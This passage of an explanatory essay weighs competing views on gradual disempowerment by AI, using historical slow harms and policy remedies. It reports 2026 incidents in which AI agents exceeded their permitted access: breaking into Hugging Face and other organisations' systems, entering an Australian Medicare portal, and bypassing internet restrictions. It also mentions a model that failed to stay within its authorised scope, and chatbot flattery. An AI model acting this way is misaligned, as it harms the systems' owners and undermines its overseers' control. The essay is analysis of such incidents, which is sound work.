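In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, and neither company knew.

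OpenAI also reviewed its past runs and found that on 18 June (19 June in Australia) an agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
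|---|---|---|
| Earliest access | April | 18 June |
| Company identifies it | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company notifies those affected | From 27 July | 10 September |
| Public announcement | 30 July | 23 September |

Anthropic began to notify the affected organisations three days after it found the incidents. OpenAI took at least 29 days, about a third of the 84 days between the access and its report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its delay left the agency unaware of a weakness in its own system, although waiting for the full facts is often sensible.

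The report then took time to move through the government. OpenAI had emailed it to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also cover why the government's own systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

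Turner's account fits these cases best. The evidence was in the companies' records for weeks or months, and Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look. There is no sign that staff had seen the problem and learned to accept it, as Vaughan's account would require.

The discoveries also count somewhat against Sahoo, because a visible crisis led both companies to search for hidden problems. They could search because every test run had left a record. A doctor who gradually stops questioning an AI's suggestions may leave no such record, unless her hospital has been testing her all along.

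## Can people intervene before the damage is permanent?

OpenAI and Anthropic found their hidden incidents because a visible crisis made them look. A slow harm may never cause such a crisis, so people would have to push back without one. Researchers disagree about whether people will do that and whether it would work.

### Will people push back?

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that pushback will get weaker as AI spreads. A government with good enough AI surveillance might predict a protest and stop it before it starts. Companies have good reasons to lobby against rules that would reduce their profits. Some remedies may also just move the problem, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people will still be able to eat, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

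Jedlička thinks accounts like this leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He expects strikes, protest movements and new regulation, and he expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's protections for workers might soften the effect of job losses, and China's government can control deployment more tightly than most. He also argues that people could react before the technology arrives. If enough of them believe AI is about to overtake them, they may redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

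He overstates his case when he says the feedback in these accounts only makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, but they expect all three to fail or backfire. So the disagreement is about how well resistance works, and neither side has much data on that.

Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But the historians he cites, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing Riots, so that example supports his case more strongly than he suggests.

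He also mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. But the studios still needed writers, so the strike cost them money every week. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this example and still predict that a similar strike would fail once AI could write the scripts.

A small model shows how both sides could be right. It is only an illustration. Let *d* be the share of an institution's work that AI does, from 0 to 1. People's discontent grows with *d*, but their leverage is the share of the work that still needs them, 1 − *d*. If pushback is discontent multiplied by leverage, then:

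change in *d* = push towards AI − *d* × (1 − *d*)

Pushback is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, rises to 0.25 when it does half, and falls to 0.09 again when it does nine-tenths. With a push of 0.2, people can hold AI's share at about 28% if it starts below 72%. With a push above 0.25, they can't stop the share from rising until AI does all the work. If the push returns to 0.2 before then, the share falls back to about 28% only if it hasn't yet passed 72%.

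In this model, Jedlička's examples are cases where people still have leverage, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens after people lose it. The model includes only leverage that comes from work. If votes and courts still gave people some influence when AI did all the work, pushback would never disappear completely.

### Is there time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about speed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of building products, persuading people to use them, and reorganising companies and laws around them. Electric generators made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit. Similarly, 40%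 of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to adjust. They consider accumulative harms such as inequality and the loss of social trust "extremely serious" but unlikely to be existential. They recommend resilience, by which they mean acting in advance to limit the damage from harms that nobody can predict exactly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

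Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the speed, time to adapt only helps if people use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that governments' efforts on resilience have been "underwhelming". They explain that resilience needs legislators, agencies and many other organisations to work together for years. A restriction may need only one official, as when the governor of Texas paused data-centre connections.

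### What would change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor say a key measure to watch is how fast people adopt new AI applications, especially for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals and courts handed such tasks to AI within a couple of years, that would be strong evidence against their view. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by a US Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is steady growth, but it doesn't show how much work those firms hand over to AI.

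They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a technical breakthrough wouldn't change their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. They do make one prediction that researchers can check sooner, which is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. But the result should worry Jedlička too, since a company that can out-argue its critics may face less of the resistance he expects.

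Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They should worry less if AI's share of the work rose for many years while elections, strikes and court cases still changed how organisations used AI. If those mechanisms stopped working first where AI had replaced the most people, that would be good evidence for their argument.

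Jedlička's view is the hardest to test. He allows that the future could look just like gradual disempowerment for a long time before a revolt interrupts it, so even a decade without one wouldn't prove him wrong. A fairer test is whether people's objections have changed anything in places where AI has displaced many of them. If they almost never have, his view would be much less plausible.

### Three slow harms from the past

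In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned most CFC sprays. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

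Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence improved, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty worked, but full recovery should take nearly 80 years from when governments agreed it.

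Leaded petrol is a much less encouraging case. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and in 1925 public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, most of which the industry funded for the next four decades.

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollution. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The lead in people's blood falls fairly quickly once they breathe in less, but the damage to a child's brain can be permanent. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive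 in 2015 had blood lead levels in early childhood above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level of concern.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would produce resistant bacteria. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Governments have taken some steps, such as the European Union's 2006 ban on using antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. But no treaty limits antibiotic use worldwide, and each prescription may help a patient today while making the drug slightly less effective for everyone later.

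Using less of an antibiotic doesn't always make it effective again. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and similar drugs in the early 1990s, and resistance in one common throat bacterium fell from 16.5% to 8.6% in four years. British doctors cut prescriptions of another type, sulphonamides, by 97% during the 1990s, but resistance in *E. coli* samples at a London hospital rose from 40% to 46%. The second case looks like hysteresis, where removing the cause of a change isn't enough to reverse it, or perhaps the change is permanent.

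| | Ozone depletion | Leaded petrol | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From warning to major action | 13 years | About 50 years in the United States | Still partial after 80 years |
| Visibility | Instruments showed a "hole" that people could see on a map | Hidden without blood tests | Each death can look like an ordinary infection |
| Substitutes | Ready within a few years | Available, but more expensive | Few new drugs, and bacteria adapt to those too |
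| Who had to change | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Oil refiners and carmakers | Millions of doctors, farmers and patients |
| Recovery | Decades | Fast for blood levels, but harm to children can be permanent | Sometimes years, sometimes not at all |

Chatbot flattery and the loss of skills to AI are both about as hard to see as lead in the blood, but flattery has more in common with CFCs. A few companies make the most popular chatbots, so they could reduce flattery for hundreds of millions of people by changing how they train their models, and a less flattering chatbot is an obvious substitute. Loss of skills is closer to antibiotic resistance. Thousands of hospitals and companies each decide how much to rely on AI, and each benefits straight away, while the loss of expertise is spread across a profession. The substitute for AI is a person who can do the work,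 and such people become harder to find as experts retire.

The lead case is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the danger spread slowly but people did not deal with it for most of the decades they had. The aerosol boycott supports Jedlička's belief in public resistance. None of the cases tests Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, because CFCs, lead and bacteria didn't make governments and companies less dependent on people. We also can't tell from three well-known cases how often societies catch slow harms in time.

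### Why prevention can look like a false alarm

Suppose the institution in the first worked example acts at the end of year 10, when its strain is at 65 units, and halves the strain added each year. Without that decision, strain would have passed the limit of 80 in year 16. Instead, it is at 58 that year and falling slowly towards 50. Someone looking back would see an expensive programme and no breakdown. They would see the same if the limit had been 120 and the institution had never been in danger.

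For this reason, people still argue about whether the year 2000 computer repairs were necessary. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Several countries that spent much less also had few failures, which supports the view that much of the spending was unnecessary. But many of those countries depended less on computers, and they could use software that others had already paid to fix.

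Scientists have a better answer for ozone because they understand the chemistry. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world without the treaty and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of skills or public trust. The best alternative is to publish a forecast before acting and then introduce the remedy in some places before others. If the places that waited get worse as predicted, it is much harder to call the remedy a waste, but the delay will have harmed people there.

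### What could people do, and what would it cost?

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but they expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that accept strict limits may lose influence to countries that don't. If they are right, limits that sacrifice less will last longer, so even someone willing to accept almost any sacrifice has a reason to keep it small.

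One fairly easy measure is to deliberately slow people down when they use AI. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, argues in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that AI systems should stop at preset steps and require a person's attention. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that slow people down in *To Trust or to Think*, including one that made people reach their own decision before they saw the AI's. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI only explained itself, but they liked these designs less.

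When a system adds too much friction, people start to dismiss its warnings out of habit. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Friction also takes time. An official who approves 200 benefit decisions a day would lose 100 minutes if the system paused for 30 seconds on each one, but only ten minutes if it paused on just the 20 riskiest.

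Friction prompts people to use their judgement, but it helps only if that judgement is good. Mitchell warns that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then nobody can step in when the AI fails. Pilots have had this problem for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but many struggled to keep track of where they were without a map display. Practice without AI should therefore include the thinking as well as the physical routine.

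Doctors who practise on real patients without AI could harm them by missing something the AI would have caught. Radiologists can avoid this by reading some scans alone and checking the AI's answer afterwards. If that takes an extra four minutes per scan, doing it for six scans a day adds 24 minutes. Sahoo would go further and reserve some major government decisions for human deliberation even where AI might decide better, because officials who never deliberate forget how. He accepts that this makes government slower. It could also make some decisions worse, which is especially serious if they concern a war or an epidemic.

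Public indicators of delegation to AI could show where such measures are needed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how complex legislation becomes, since complexity is a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Leaded petrol shows how valuable a good indicator can be. In the early 1980s the US government was considering weaker limits on lead in petrol. Then a national health survey showed that average blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. By 1986 regulators had cut the permitted amount by about 90%.

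A count of AI decisions is easier to fake than a blood test, because a company could lower it by having a manager click "approve" on each one. Indicators of delegation would need spot checks, such as how long managers spend on each decision and how often they change what the AI decided. Publishing the numbers is cheap, but Mitchell points out that measurement isn't enough if nobody acts on it.

Intervening takes money, and Sahoo wants constitutions to require a supermajority to change prevention budgets. An ordinary law may not be enough. In 2010 the US Congress created a fund for preventing disease, and in 2012 it cut the fund by $6.25 billion over nine years to help cover payments to doctors. Sahoo acknowledges that protected money can't be moved to a more urgent emergency and can keep a useless programme going. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol offers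 a compromise. Donor countries renegotiate its funding every three years, which protects the money from sudden crises while still allowing regular review.

A fallback system lets people switch the AI off without losing the service. In May 2021, criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service, and hospitals kept going partly by returning to pen and paper. This works only if staff still know how to run a hospital on paper. A fallback therefore needs regular drills and some spare staff, both of which look wasteful in years without a failure.

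Expiry dates would end permission to use an AI system unless its operator justified a renewal, for instance by showing that its staff could still do the work without it. In practice, renewal can become the default. When 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent, though it let the other two lapse in 2020. An expiry date also does little without a fallback, because a hospital that can't work without its AI will renew the permission whatever the review finds.

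Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a stronger justification if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Indicators, drills and practice restrict almost nobody, so governments could start with those now. Compulsory expiry dates restrict every operator, including careful ones, and seem justified mainly where a system would be very hard to remove later.

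### What do the 2026 pauses show?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

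OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any work in which they used tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in training that had bypassed its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

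These decisions suggest that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up training time while its rivals were releasing new models. But the companies chose what to pause and when to start again, and the August pauses lasted only weeks.

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. This competitive pressure is also the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

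Within seven months, the same company weakened a general promise to pause and then paused some of its work after a break-in. These decisions are consistent, because a company that carries on as normal after a break-in risks lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so stopping may hurt it less. It faces no such pressure to keep a promise about future dangers or to act on slow harms, and doing either puts it at a greater disadvantage as competitors catch up.

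Some halts didn't need an incident, though. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI could act on a measurement because it was already testing for that problem. None of these pauses followed a measured decline in users' skills or a measured rise in their dependence on chatbots, and the companies' safety frameworks don't track either.
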